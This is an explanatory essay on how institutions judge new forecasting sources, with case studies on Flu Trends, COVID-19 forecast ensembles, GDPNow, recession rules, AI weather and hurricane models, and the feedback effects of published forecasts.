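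Health agencies mostly used Google Flu Trends to supplement their own surveillance. In 2013 Lyn Finelli, who led flu surveillance at the CDC, told Nature that she looked at Flu Trends "all the time", alongside the official systems, to see whether she was missing anything. The CDC kept collecting its own data, so although the errors embarrassed Google, the agency could still track flu. Some researchers used Google's estimates in their own flu forecasts, which could then repeat its errors unnoticed. Google adjusted the model again for 2013–14, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (2014) describes. It stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a 2021 review of new ways to track outbreaks.

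### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In early April 2020, when nobody had a track record on the new disease, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week the hub collected forecasts from many research groups and companies, combined them into one, and kept them all in a public archive. The CDC used the combined forecast in its official communications. By May 2022 the archive held forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (2022).

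The main evidence for combining COVID-19 forecasts was that combined forecasts had done better than single models for influenza, Ebola and dengue. The CDC relied on the method's record with those diseases and hoped it would carry over to COVID-19.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 79 weeks of forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead. The combined forecast had 39% less error than a simple baseline that kept weekly deaths at their current level. Its 95% ranges, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time, did so 90% of the time.

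Of the 26 other models in the study, nine did no better than the baseline, so a health department that picked one of the 26 at random in 2020 would have had about a one-in-three chance of choosing one of those nine. The combined forecast ranked first less often than any of the others, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. That reliability is valuable to an institution that cannot yet tell which model is good.

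The combined forecast was less useful when the pandemic changed direction. It tended to predict too few deaths as waves grew and too many as they shrank. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. The study covers more than half a million predictions but only a few national waves, so it offers little evidence about turning points.

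Case forecasts were harder to trust. People usually die some weeks after they test positive, so death forecasters can use the cases already reported, and nearly all the models did. Case forecasters have no equally good early signal and must predict infections that have not yet happened, which depend on new variants and on how people behave. Cramer and colleagues suggest that the lag between cases and deaths may make deaths easier to predict, although they did not test case forecasts.

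Velma Lopez of the CDC and her colleagues later found that most case forecasts beat a simple baseline overall but failed when cases were changing fast. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasts' 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The hub had already responded in 2021 by publishing its combined case forecasts for shorter periods ahead, while still publishing death forecasts for up to four weeks ahead. It could treat them differently because it had archived and scored both from the start.

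### GDPNow and the gold rush of 2025

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta took up a new economic indicator more slowly. Its GDPNow model estimates economic growth in the current quarter from monthly data such as spending, construction and trade. Staff began using versions of the model in 2011 but did not publish its estimates until 2014. Investors and newspapers follow GDPNow closely, but the bank says it is not an official forecast. By the start of 2025, its last estimate before each official figure was released had been off by about 0.8 percentage points on average.

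On 28 February 2025, GDPNow's estimate of annualised growth in the first quarter fell from 2.3% to −1.5%. A few days later it reached −2.8%. The main cause was a large rise in imports in January, much of it gold. Traders were moving bullion from Europe to New York in case President Trump put tariffs on it.

When statisticians calculate GDP from spending, they subtract imports, because spending on foreign goods is not domestic production. They leave out gold bought as an investment, because it doesn't count as spending. GDPNow used monthly trade figures that included this gold, so it subtracted gold imports that had never been counted as spending.

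Within about a week, the Atlanta Fed began publishing a version of its model adjusted for gold. At the end of April, the standard model's final estimate was −2.7% and the adjusted model's was −1.5%. The first official figure was −0.3%. Gold therefore accounted for half of the standard model's 2.4-point error. Companies were also stocking up on other foreign goods before the tariffs, which made the quarter unusually hard to estimate.

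The bank then made the gold adjustment part of its standard model. It could find the problem quickly because GDPNow adds up separate components of GDP, and anyone could see that the fall came from trade. Outsiders could not examine Flu Trends this way because Google never published the full list of searches it used. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in March, but anyone who sold shares because of the headline number was less protected from the error.

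### Recession rules with long records

Two older indicators gave doubtful alarms between 2022 and 2024, although both had a seemingly perfect record.

One such indicator is the inverted yield curve. The US government normally pays more interest on ten-year bonds than on three-month bills. The curve is inverted when it pays less, which probably means investors expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates, often because they foresee a weak economy. An inversion came before each of the eight American recessions from 1969 to 2020. The curve inverted again in late 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years. In May 2023 the New York Fed's yield-curve model estimated a roughly 70% chance that the economy would be in recession a year later. The economy instead grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024.

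The record covers half a century but only eight recessions. A signal that is right 69% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of being right eight times in a row. Much of the record is also a backtest, because only four of the recessions came after the economist Campbell Harvey described the pattern in 1986. One of those four was the pandemic recession of 2020, and bond investors can't have foreseen the virus in 2019. Harvey warned in early 2023 that the new signal might be false.

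The other indicator is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. In backtests, the rule identified every recession since 1970 soon after it began, but it had no live record when Sahm published it. Its first live success came in 2020, when the recession was obvious without it.

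In August 2024, new unemployment figures pushed the Sahm rule's measure to 0.53 percentage points, just above its recession threshold. Sahm said she did not think the economy was in recession. Unemployment usually rises because companies lay people off, but part of this rise came from immigrants and others entering the job market faster than companies could hire them. The measure fell back below the threshold that autumn.

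Neither alarm forced an institution to act. Days before the Sahm rule gave its signal, the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, had called it a "statistical regularity" that need not hold. But Sahm had designed the rule to trigger automatic government payments to people when unemployment crossed its threshold, at a total cost of about 0.7% of GDP in the first year. Had Congress adopted her proposal, the August 2024 signal would have triggered roughly $200 billion in payments. Some economists might have welcomed the payments as unemployment rose, but the government would have been responding to a recession that wasn't happening.

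### A market that never opened

The Policy Analysis Market failed before it produced any forecasts. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded its development from 2001. Traders were to bet small sums on the economic health, political stability and military activity of eight Middle Eastern countries, starting in October 2003.

The evidence for DARPA's project came from markets on other subjects. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, had predicted presidential vote shares well since 1988, and the computer company Hewlett-Packard had used internal markets to forecast its sales. Economic Derivatives, the banks' market in economic statistics, was less than a year old. None of this showed whether a market could predict unrest in Jordan, and DARPA was running the project partly to find out.

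On 28 July 2003, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the Pentagon's planned Policy Analysis Market as a way to bet on terrorism. The project's website had listed examples such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Critics found it grotesque that people might profit from a murder, and some worried that terrorists would bet on their own plans. The Pentagon cancelled the market on 29 July, and John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, resigned soon afterwards.

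A longer record would not have answered the moral objection, and the market would have needed years to build one. Suppose it had listed four questions about each of the eight countries every quarter, or 128 a year. It would have taken about three years to collect the 400 independent questions needed to compare two sources whose forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points. But a war would affect several countries at once, so the results would not be independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same quarter, the comparison would have taken about 13 years.

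American intelligence agencies returned to the idea in 2011 and began funding public forecasting tournaments. These relied mainly on volunteers who gave probabilities, and produced the first superforecasters. The tournaments had a similar purpose to the Policy Analysis Market, but they looked like research rather than gambling, and the organisers could collect a track record before anyone asked whether a policy should depend on the forecasts.

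### Would a longer record have helped?

A longer record helps when a source is unreliable in normal conditions and nobody has noticed yet. It helps much less when conditions change. Both kinds of failure occurred in these cases:

| Failure | Record beforehand | Main cause | Would a longer record have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIVAC's withheld forecast, 1952 | None | The team distrusted an untested program | Yes |
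| UNIVAC's errors, 1954 | One presidential election | A poor model and a typing error | Probably |
| Flu Trends, spring 2009 | Five years without a pandemic | A new kind of outbreak | Only if it had included a pandemic |
| Flu Trends, 2012–13 | Nine years, including a pandemic | Probably changes to Google's search engine, and news coverage | No |
| COVID-19 case forecasts | Months | New variants and changes in behaviour | Only by revealing the weakness sooner |
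| GDPNow, early 2025 | More than 13 years | Gold imports | No |
| Yield curve and Sahm rule, 2022–24 | About 50 years, mostly backtests | An unusual recovery from the pandemic | Not much |

The UNIVAC team could have tested their program further without waiting for another election. CBS had given them hourly returns from 1944 and 1948, and running the finished program on those returns would have shown whether it tended to exaggerate early swings. Two elections could not have proved the program reliable, but they would have been better evidence than a hunch that the answer looked wrong.

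Google Flu Trends had more data behind it in 2012 than in 2009, but its maximum error was larger. Its long record made the failure harder to see, because the good years kept the overall correlation high. Users needed to compare its estimates regularly with the CDC's figures, which arrived only a week or two later. The estimates had been too high for more than a year before Nature reported the problem in February 2013.

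Recession rules are harder to check in this way, because recessions are so rare that a rule may give no testable signal for a decade. An institution can still ask whether the reason behind the rule applies. Sahm did this in 2024, when she looked at why unemployment had risen. Remington Rand could have done it in 1952 by asking whether the states that had already voted heavily for Eisenhower were unusual. Such reasoning can mislead, because people can nearly always find a reason to ignore an unwelcome signal. Many economists explained away the inverted yield curve in 2006, and a severe recession followed.

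We cannot estimate from these five cases how often new indicators fail, because famous failures are over-represented among them. Hardly anyone mentions that Flu Trends covered 28 countries by 2011, or that an early comparison in Australia found that it matched official surveillance remarkably well. Gradual successes, such as weather services' adoption of machine-learned models, are also less memorable than spectacular failures. Dull failures are mostly forgotten too, such as that of the Monrobot, NBC's small computer, on election night in 1952. It got on air about 25 minutes before UNIVAC's first broadcast forecast, but gave Eisenhower odds of only six to five.

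## How did weather services bring in machine-learned forecasts?

Weather services adopted AI forecasts in stages and published scores along the way. The models behind these forecasts are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, not language models. Each model predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, up to 15 days out. It can finish in minutes on a single chip, whereas a physics-based model needs a supercomputer to solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move.

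### Eighteen months of testing in Europe

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs the world's leading physics-based global model. It also has its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). By February 2025 ECMWF had tested an experimental version of AIFS for 18 months, according to the Financial Times article *Weather forecasting takes big step forward with Europe's new AI system* (2025).

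For much of that time the two models ran in parallel. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) reported in *AIFS* that the AI model was running four times a day beside the physics-based one, with its forecasts open to the public. They scored its forecasts of the upper air, surface weather and tropical cyclone tracks against direct observations and against "analyses", which are ECMWF's best reconstructions of the whole atmosphere at a given moment. ECMWF has archived the forecasts since February 2024, so anyone could check a year of them before the model became operational.

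ECMWF brought in its machine-learned forecasts on 25 February 2025. It announced gains of up to 20% over physics-based models and said each forecast used roughly 1,000 times less energy (ECMWF, 2025). The 20% was the best result on any measure, not the average. On 1 July ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. Its grid points are 31 km apart, compared with 9 km in the physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, *Newsletter #184*).

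ECMWF kept its physics-based model running and could not easily have switched it off, because AIFS depends on it. AIFS learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and each forecast starts from an analysis that the physics-based system produces. An AI forecaster that reads market prices depends on the market in a similar way.

The AI model was clearly worse at the important task of predicting hurricane strength. In the 2025 season it predicted the tracks of storms better than ECMWF's physics-based model but had essentially no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). "No skill" means no better than a simple rule based on past storms.

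One likely cause is that training these models usually penalises the square of each error, and forecasting the average of the possible outcomes minimises the expected penalty. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B tomorrow, with winds of 200 km/h in the town it hits and 40 km/h in the other. The best forecast by this measure is 120 km/h for both towns, which puts the storm in roughly the right area but makes it far too weak.

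An ECMWF experiment fits this explanation. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares models trained with and without "rollout", which also penalises errors several forecast steps ahead, when the storm's position is less certain. The model trained with rollout, which mirrored the operational set-up, predicted storm tracks well but greatly underestimated storm strength. A model trained without rollout kept most of the gain in track accuracy. On strength, it matched the physics-based model up to 36 hours ahead and beat it beyond that.

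In August 2026, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fix for AIFS's forecasts of storm strength. In a backtest on 2025, it cut the error to a third of its previous size, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). But the fix applies only to the single forecast, and hurricane forecasters rely more on the ensemble. So a year and a half after AIFS became operational, anyone preparing for a hurricane still had reason to distrust part of its output, despite its excellent overall scores.

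### DeepMind at the National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. In June 2025, its forecasters began to see live predictions from a Google DeepMind cyclone model. DeepMind trained the model on global weather and also on a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, which helps explain why it predicts storm strength much better than AIFS.

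The model had no public live record at that point, so the evidence was a backtest on the storms of 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) reports that the model's five-day track forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's true position than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and that it predicted storm strength more accurately than a leading American model. Researchers at Colorado State University evaluated the model and found it at least as good as the best operational ones, but still wanted to see this confirmed in real time.

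The centre took a similar view. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2025 as a season of experimentation. The centre tested the tools with its partners, then forecasters began using them as guidance during the season as they gained experience. In the terms used earlier, the model went from being watched to informing a judgement within a few months, but it never triggered a warning by itself.

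The official results came out in March 2026 in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), which compared the average errors of the centre's forecasts and DeepMind's on the same occasions. The table converts the report's figures to kilometres and kilometres per hour.

| | Source | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (km) | Official | 58 | 151 | 312 |
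| | DeepMind | 49 | 123 | 321 |
| Eastern Pacific track (km) | Official | 51 | 97 | 207 |
| | DeepMind | 51 | 84 | 162 |
| Atlantic wind speed (km/h) | Official | 17 | 27 | 38 |
| | DeepMind | 17 | 27 | 41 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed (km/h) | Official | 15 | 19 | 26 |
| | DeepMind | 16 | 24 | 31 |

DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than any other single model in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and usually better than the official forecast. Its wind speed predictions were about as accurate as the official forecast in the Atlantic, but less accurate at every range in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions, which may account for some of their accuracy.

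DeepMind's lead over ECMWF's main physics-based model was less impressive in the live season than in the backtest. Five days ahead, it was 90 km in the eastern Pacific but only about 3 km in the Atlantic. The two comparisons differ slightly, because the backtest used ECMWF's ensemble and the official tables list its single forecast. The samples are also small. The Atlantic figure comes from 59 forecasts, issued every six hours for at most 11 storms, and the comparison leaves out storms from before the model was available.

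The model's best-known success came with Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the model with helping the centre predict the storm's rapid strengthening and landfall. According to slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were comparable to the official ones or slightly better. Hogsett says the AI guidance was very valuable for Melissa, but that traditional models did better on other storms and that the centre does not like to judge a tool by one success or failure.

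The evaluators were not entirely independent of DeepMind, which lists Cangialosi, Martinez and Hogsett as co-authors of its paper in Nature, along with Kate Musgrave, who led the evaluation at Colorado State. The centre scores every model by the same rules, which leaves little room for favouritism, but an institution with less settled rules should want an outside scorer.

Early results for 2026 are even better. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track error was as much as 30% below that of the official forecast, according to figures Lowry obtained from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre and another co-author. On wind speed, the model was again level with the official forecast, and a weighted combination of several models beat both. In October, Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that three days before Hurricane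 Isaias made landfall in Florida, DeepMind had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles were at least a day late and too far west.

Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Official verification of the year's forecasts will probably appear in spring 2027, and the Atlantic portion will cover few strong storms.

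Average error also doesn't measure how consistent a forecast is from one run to the next, which matters to people who order evacuations. The model's track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, had the smallest errors of any source, but the early forecasts shifted sharply between runs. The centre's forecasters change their track gradually, at some loss of accuracy, because a county cannot start and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

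### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Indian farmers who plant at the first rain can lose their seed if a dry spell follows. In 2025 the Ministry of Agriculture sent 38 million farmers forecasts, up to four weeks ahead, of when the lasting rains would begin.

A team led from the University of Chicago first compared how well six AI weather models predicted the start of the Indian monsoon, as *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes. Global scores were not enough to choose a model, because a model that is excellent at forecasting temperature over Europe can be poor at forecasting when the monsoon will start. The team chose AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, then blended their rainfall forecasts with a statistical model based on past onset dates. The blended forecast gave the probability that the monsoon would start in each of the next four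 weeks, for squares of land about 200 km across.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) tested the blend on the years 2000 to 2024, forecasting each year with a blend fitted to the other 24. This prevents the blend from being fitted to the outcomes it is tested on, but it gives less protection against leakage in the underlying weather models. AIFS was trained on ERA5, which covers the same period, so its training data probably included some of the test years. The sample is also modest, because it covers only 25 monsoons and neighbouring squares tend to have early or late rains together, so they are not fully independent tests.

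Because the models' skill varied from place to place, the team selected 32 squares for possible use, based partly on how well the models had done there and partly on how often the rains have a false start. An institution can do the same with any new source, relying on it for the questions where it has shown skill and giving no forecast on the others.

The forecasts went out by text message. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) says the organisation designed the messages with the ministry and tested them on farmers. This work was worthwhile because four probabilities do not help a farmer who cannot tell whether they mean "plant now" or "wait".

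In 2025, the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* reports that the blend predicted the resulting two-week dry spell 15 days ahead, when the historical average would have suggested advancing rain. That is impressive, but it is one event, reported by the project's own partners. The number of farmers shows how much was at stake, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence of accuracy, because all 38 million received forecasts of the same monsoon.

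### A flood forecast that releases money

In all these cases somebody still chose what to do after reading the forecast. Some aid agencies go further and agree in advance that a forecast will release money. In 2020 the United Nations' emergency fund and its partners set two thresholds for floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh:

- If a global flood model gave more than a 50% chance of a flood of a size expected once in five years, agencies would start preparing, up to ten days ahead.
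- If Bangladesh's own forecasting centre then predicted that the river would rise 85 cm above its official danger level, they would deliver the aid, up to five days ahead.

The forecasts crossed the first threshold on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The fund provided $5.2 million, and help began to reach families before the flood peaked.

If the global model is calibrated, nearly half of the alarms that only just pass 50% will be false. The agencies could accept this because a false alarm at that stage led only to some unnecessary preparation, and a second forecast, made closer to the event by a different body, could catch the error. Neither forecast depended on the new AI weather models. An agency that wanted to use one here would need its record at these thresholds on this river, because it couldn't work out from average accuracy across the world's rivers how often money would be released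 on a false alarm.

### Weather beyond the record

A model that learns from past weather might fail in weather more extreme than any it learned from, which is when warnings matter most. Early evidence suggested that this happens. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models on record-breaking local heat, cold and wind, and found that they did worse than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record.

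Two studies from October 2026 argue that this test was unfair, because the three AI models predict an average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that tomorrow's high will be 38°C and a 10% chance that it will be 44°C, where the record is 42°C. The average is 38.6°C. On the one day in ten when the record is broken, this forecast will be 5.4 degrees too low, even though it is a perfect forecast of the average. Such a forecast will always score badly if researchers test it only on days when records were broken. An ensemble avoids the problem, because about five of its 50 members should be above 42°C.

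*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with a physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. It counted a record whenever a place exceeded its highest temperature for that month and time of day between 1979 and 2017. Three days ahead, two Google models had Brier scores for record heat that were 21% and 24% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the better AI model.

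A statistical correction that takes little computation reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, about the same as the AI model's. The corrected forecasts still had worse Brier scores because they now predicted records too often. Weather services can therefore get part of the AI model's advantage over the raw physics-based forecast without using AI.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles up to ten days ahead, raising the threshold in steps above the old records. The ensembles kept their lead for heat and cold at almost every step, and their lead for heat grew. For wind, their lead shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts extended further ahead.

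Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicts record heat too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicts extreme records too often. The two studies judged the forecasts against different reconstructions of the weather, which may explain much of the disagreement. Van Velthoven and colleagues showed with older forecasts that changing only the reconstruction can reverse the ranking of two models. Wessel and colleagues confirmed their results with weather station measurements.

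Together, the studies are good evidence that AI models do not generally fail when weather breaks local records. But both cover only 2022. A local record for March may also be an ordinary temperature for July or for a place further south, so the training data will often include similar weather. The results are weaker evidence of how the models would handle an event with no close parallel anywhere.

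### Why weather records build quickly

ECMWF could learn more about AIFS in 18 months than a central bank could learn in decades about a forecaster of its own decisions, because new weather arrives every few days. As shown earlier, the number of separate periods matters more than the total number of questions. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts for 710 separate times in one year, at thousands of places. Neighbouring places share a heatwave, so the total number of scores overstates the evidence, but a heatwave in Spain has little bearing on the weather in Canada a month later.

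Weather archives also make new models easier to test. Researchers can train a model on data up to one year and test it on the next, and old temperature records contain no hints about later events, unlike the text that language models learn from. When DeepMind or ECMWF changes a model, it can test the new version on past storms instead of waiting for new ones. Finally, forecasting a storm does not change its course.

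| | Weather | Elections | Wars | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many separate outcomes? | Many places, every day | A few, often decided by one national swing | Very few | About eight decisions a year at the Federal Reserve |
| Do old cases resemble new ones? | Mostly, though the climate is warming | Partly, as parties and voters change | Often not | Partly, as policy and the economy change |
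| Can the forecast affect the outcome? | No | Possibly, through voters and donors | Yes, if a government acts on a warning | Yes, because central banks watch expectations |

Daily temperature forecasts have all these advantages, but Atlantic hurricanes and the Indian monsoon supply only a few outcomes a year, so the evidence for those forecasts is still thinner than their publicity suggests. Interest rates are perhaps the most promising of the other three subjects. Pooling the decisions of a dozen central banks would give about a hundred outcomes a year, but many would not be independent because they would be responses to the same oil price or financial crisis.

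## What happens to a forecast once people act on it?

A forecast can influence a bank run or a war, unlike a storm, because the people whose choices decide the outcome may have read it. Feedback is the effect that publishing or acting on a forecast has on the outcome it predicts. It can make a forecast come true when it would otherwise have been wrong, or the reverse. Either way, it distorts the forecaster's track record.

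The best-known account is a parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948). He imagined the Last National Bank, which was solvent and well run in 1932 when a rumour spread that it could not repay its depositors. They rushed to withdraw their savings, and within two days it could not. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which most people now call self-defeating.

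Anyone who spread the rumour could later point to the closed bank as proof. Merton called this a "reign of error". His real-world example was American trade unions that barred Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. In industries where unions later admitted them, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which suggests that the exclusion had been causing it. The bank parable is an extreme case, because before the United States had deposit insurance, runs typically destroyed only banks that were already weak.

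### Can a published forecast still be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. Two 1954 papers, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts, proved this too pessimistic. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a number that will still be right after they do.

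Suppose a health ministry announces a probability *p* that hospitals will run out of beds this winter. The higher the number, the more people get vaccinated, so the true chance is

0.6 − 0.5*p*

If the ministry says nothing, which we can treat as *p* = 0, the chance is 60%. If it announces 60%, the chance falls to 30% and the forecast is badly wrong. To be right, the announced probability must equal the chance that results from it:

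*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4

If the ministry announces 40%, the chance of a shortage really is 40%.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability *p* that a bank will fail. The higher the number, the more depositors leave, so suppose the true chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If the paper publishes nothing, the risk is 10%. If it prints 10%, the risk rises to 18%. The only forecast that matches the risk it produces is 50%, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. That forecast is accurate, but publishing it makes the bank five times as likely to fail as it would have been with no forecast.

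In general, if the chance is *a* + *bp*, the only self-consistent forecast is *a*/(1 − *b*). For the bank, this forecast is five times the underlying risk, so a rise in the underlying risk from 10% to 12% moves it from 50% to 60%. When feedback is strongly self-fulfilling, a small mistake about the underlying risk therefore becomes a large one in the forecast.

Forecasters don't have to know these formulas to find the consistent number. If the ministry uses each winter's result as its forecast for the next, its forecasts will run 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, and the error will halve each time. The newspaper's forecasts would rise from 10% to 18% to 24.4% and eventually approach 50%. But this fails if people overreact. If each extra point in the forecast cut the risk by more than a point, the ministry's corrections would overshoot by more each year.

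A consistent forecast always exists in examples like these because people respond gradually. The true chance can't be below an announced probability of zero or above an announced probability of 100%. If the true chance changes smoothly as the announced probability rises from zero to 100%, it must equal the announced probability somewhere.

This argument fails when a rule triggers action at a set forecast. Suppose a government sends food to a region whenever the published chance of a shortage is 50% or more, and the food cuts that chance from 70% to 20%. No published forecast can then be right, because any forecast of 50% or more makes the true chance 20%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 70%. Whole economies can have a similar problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved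 economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found a way round the trigger problem. The forecaster chooses at random between a number just below 50% and one just above it. If the higher number comes up 40% of the time, the average risk of a food shortage is

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70% = 50%

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn to make calibrated forecasts, so that events given about a 50% chance happen half the time, without knowing how people respond to the forecasts. One suitable algorithm tracks how far outcomes were above or below earlier forecasts, gives more weight to similar cases, and picks the next forecast so that the errors should balance.

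This is a strong mathematical result but of limited use to a central bank. It assumes that people always respond to the same forecast in the same way, and halving the error takes about four times as many forecasts. The food example also shows that calibration can be of little use. The government would send food at random and half the regions would run short, whereas sending it every time would keep the risk of running short at 20%.

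### Why an accurate forecast can be a bad one to publish

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a lender that thinks a customer is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

When people act on a model's forecasts, they can change the outcomes, so there are two standards for judging the model. It is *stable* if no other model would have better predicted the outcomes that followed its use. It is *optimal* if no other model would score better when each is judged on the outcomes its own use would produce. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability can be judged in hindsight, while optimality depends on what would have happened under a different forecast. An institution can therefore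 check for stability in its own records, but to check for optimality it has to publish different forecasts or make a good guess about how people would respond to them.

The table applies this to the hospitals and the bank. If the announced probability is *p* and the resulting chance of the event is *g*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *g*)² + *g*(1 − *g*).

| Announced | Chance of a bed shortage | Brier score | Chance the bank fails | Brier score |
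|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.60 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.45 | 18% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 42% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 58% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.10 |

For the bank, the stable forecast of 50% has the worst score in the column. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have the best, because each pushes the outcome most of the way towards itself. Perdomo constructed a similar case, in which an almost perfectly calibrated forecast has the largest possible squared error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods that search for a stable model can also end up at the worst one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly, but only under fairly strict mathematical conditions.

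A better score does not solve the newspaper's problem either. The Brier score is 0.10 whether the paper announces 0% and the bank nearly always survives, or announces 100% and it nearly always fails, though depositors would prefer the first. For the hospitals, announcing 42.5% gives the best score, but announcing 100% would prevent the most shortages. A ministry that cared only about preventing shortages would be tempted to exaggerate every winter. People would presumably notice that most of the predicted shortages never came, and the warnings would lose their effect.

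An institution has to decide separately whether a forecast is accurate and whether publishing it does good. A bank supervisor can keep its own forecast about a bank private and quietly help that bank. It can't keep a market's forecast private, because the price is already public.

### When officials steer by forecasts of their own behaviour

Central banks have a version of this problem even if they publish nothing. Inflation depends partly on what the central bank does, so a good forecast of inflation includes a forecast of the bank's actions.

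One idea from the 1990s was that a central bank could raise interest rates whenever private forecasts showed inflation above target. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that if the bank follows such a rule strictly, usually no set of expectations can turn out right. Suppose the target is 2% and traders learn of a shock that will push inflation to 3% unless the bank raises rates. If they forecast 2% because they trust the bank to respond, the bank has no reason to raise rates, and inflation reaches 3%. If they forecast 3%, the bank raises rates and inflation comes in at 2%.

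A less strict rule avoids the contradiction, but the more strongly the bank responds to the forecast, the weaker the signal it gets and the more damage a small error does. In a much simpler model than theirs, suppose the bank's response lowers inflation by *k* points for each point by which the forecast exceeds a 2% target. A shock that would have added one point to inflation then adds only 1/(1 + *k*) of a point, and traders forecast that smaller rise. They forecast 2.2% if *k* is 4 and 2.05% if *k* is 19. If the bank misreads the forecast by a tenth of a point, its response moves inflation by a mistaken 0.4 points in the first case and 1.9 points in the second.

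Bernanke and Woodford also found that rules based on forecasts can allow several sets of expectations, each of which would prove correct if people held it. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott studied the same difficulty with share prices in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009). Suppose a supervisor wants to rescue any bank whose shares would be worth less than 50 without a rescue, and a rescue adds 20 to their value. Shares that would be worth 40 will trade at 60, because investors expect a rescue. Shares worth 60 will also trade at 60, because that bank needs no help. The supervisor can no longer tell from the price which bank is in trouble, even though every investor knows. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that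 regulators want to see a very low price for Citibank before they intervene, but that the price may rise if investors expect them to intervene.

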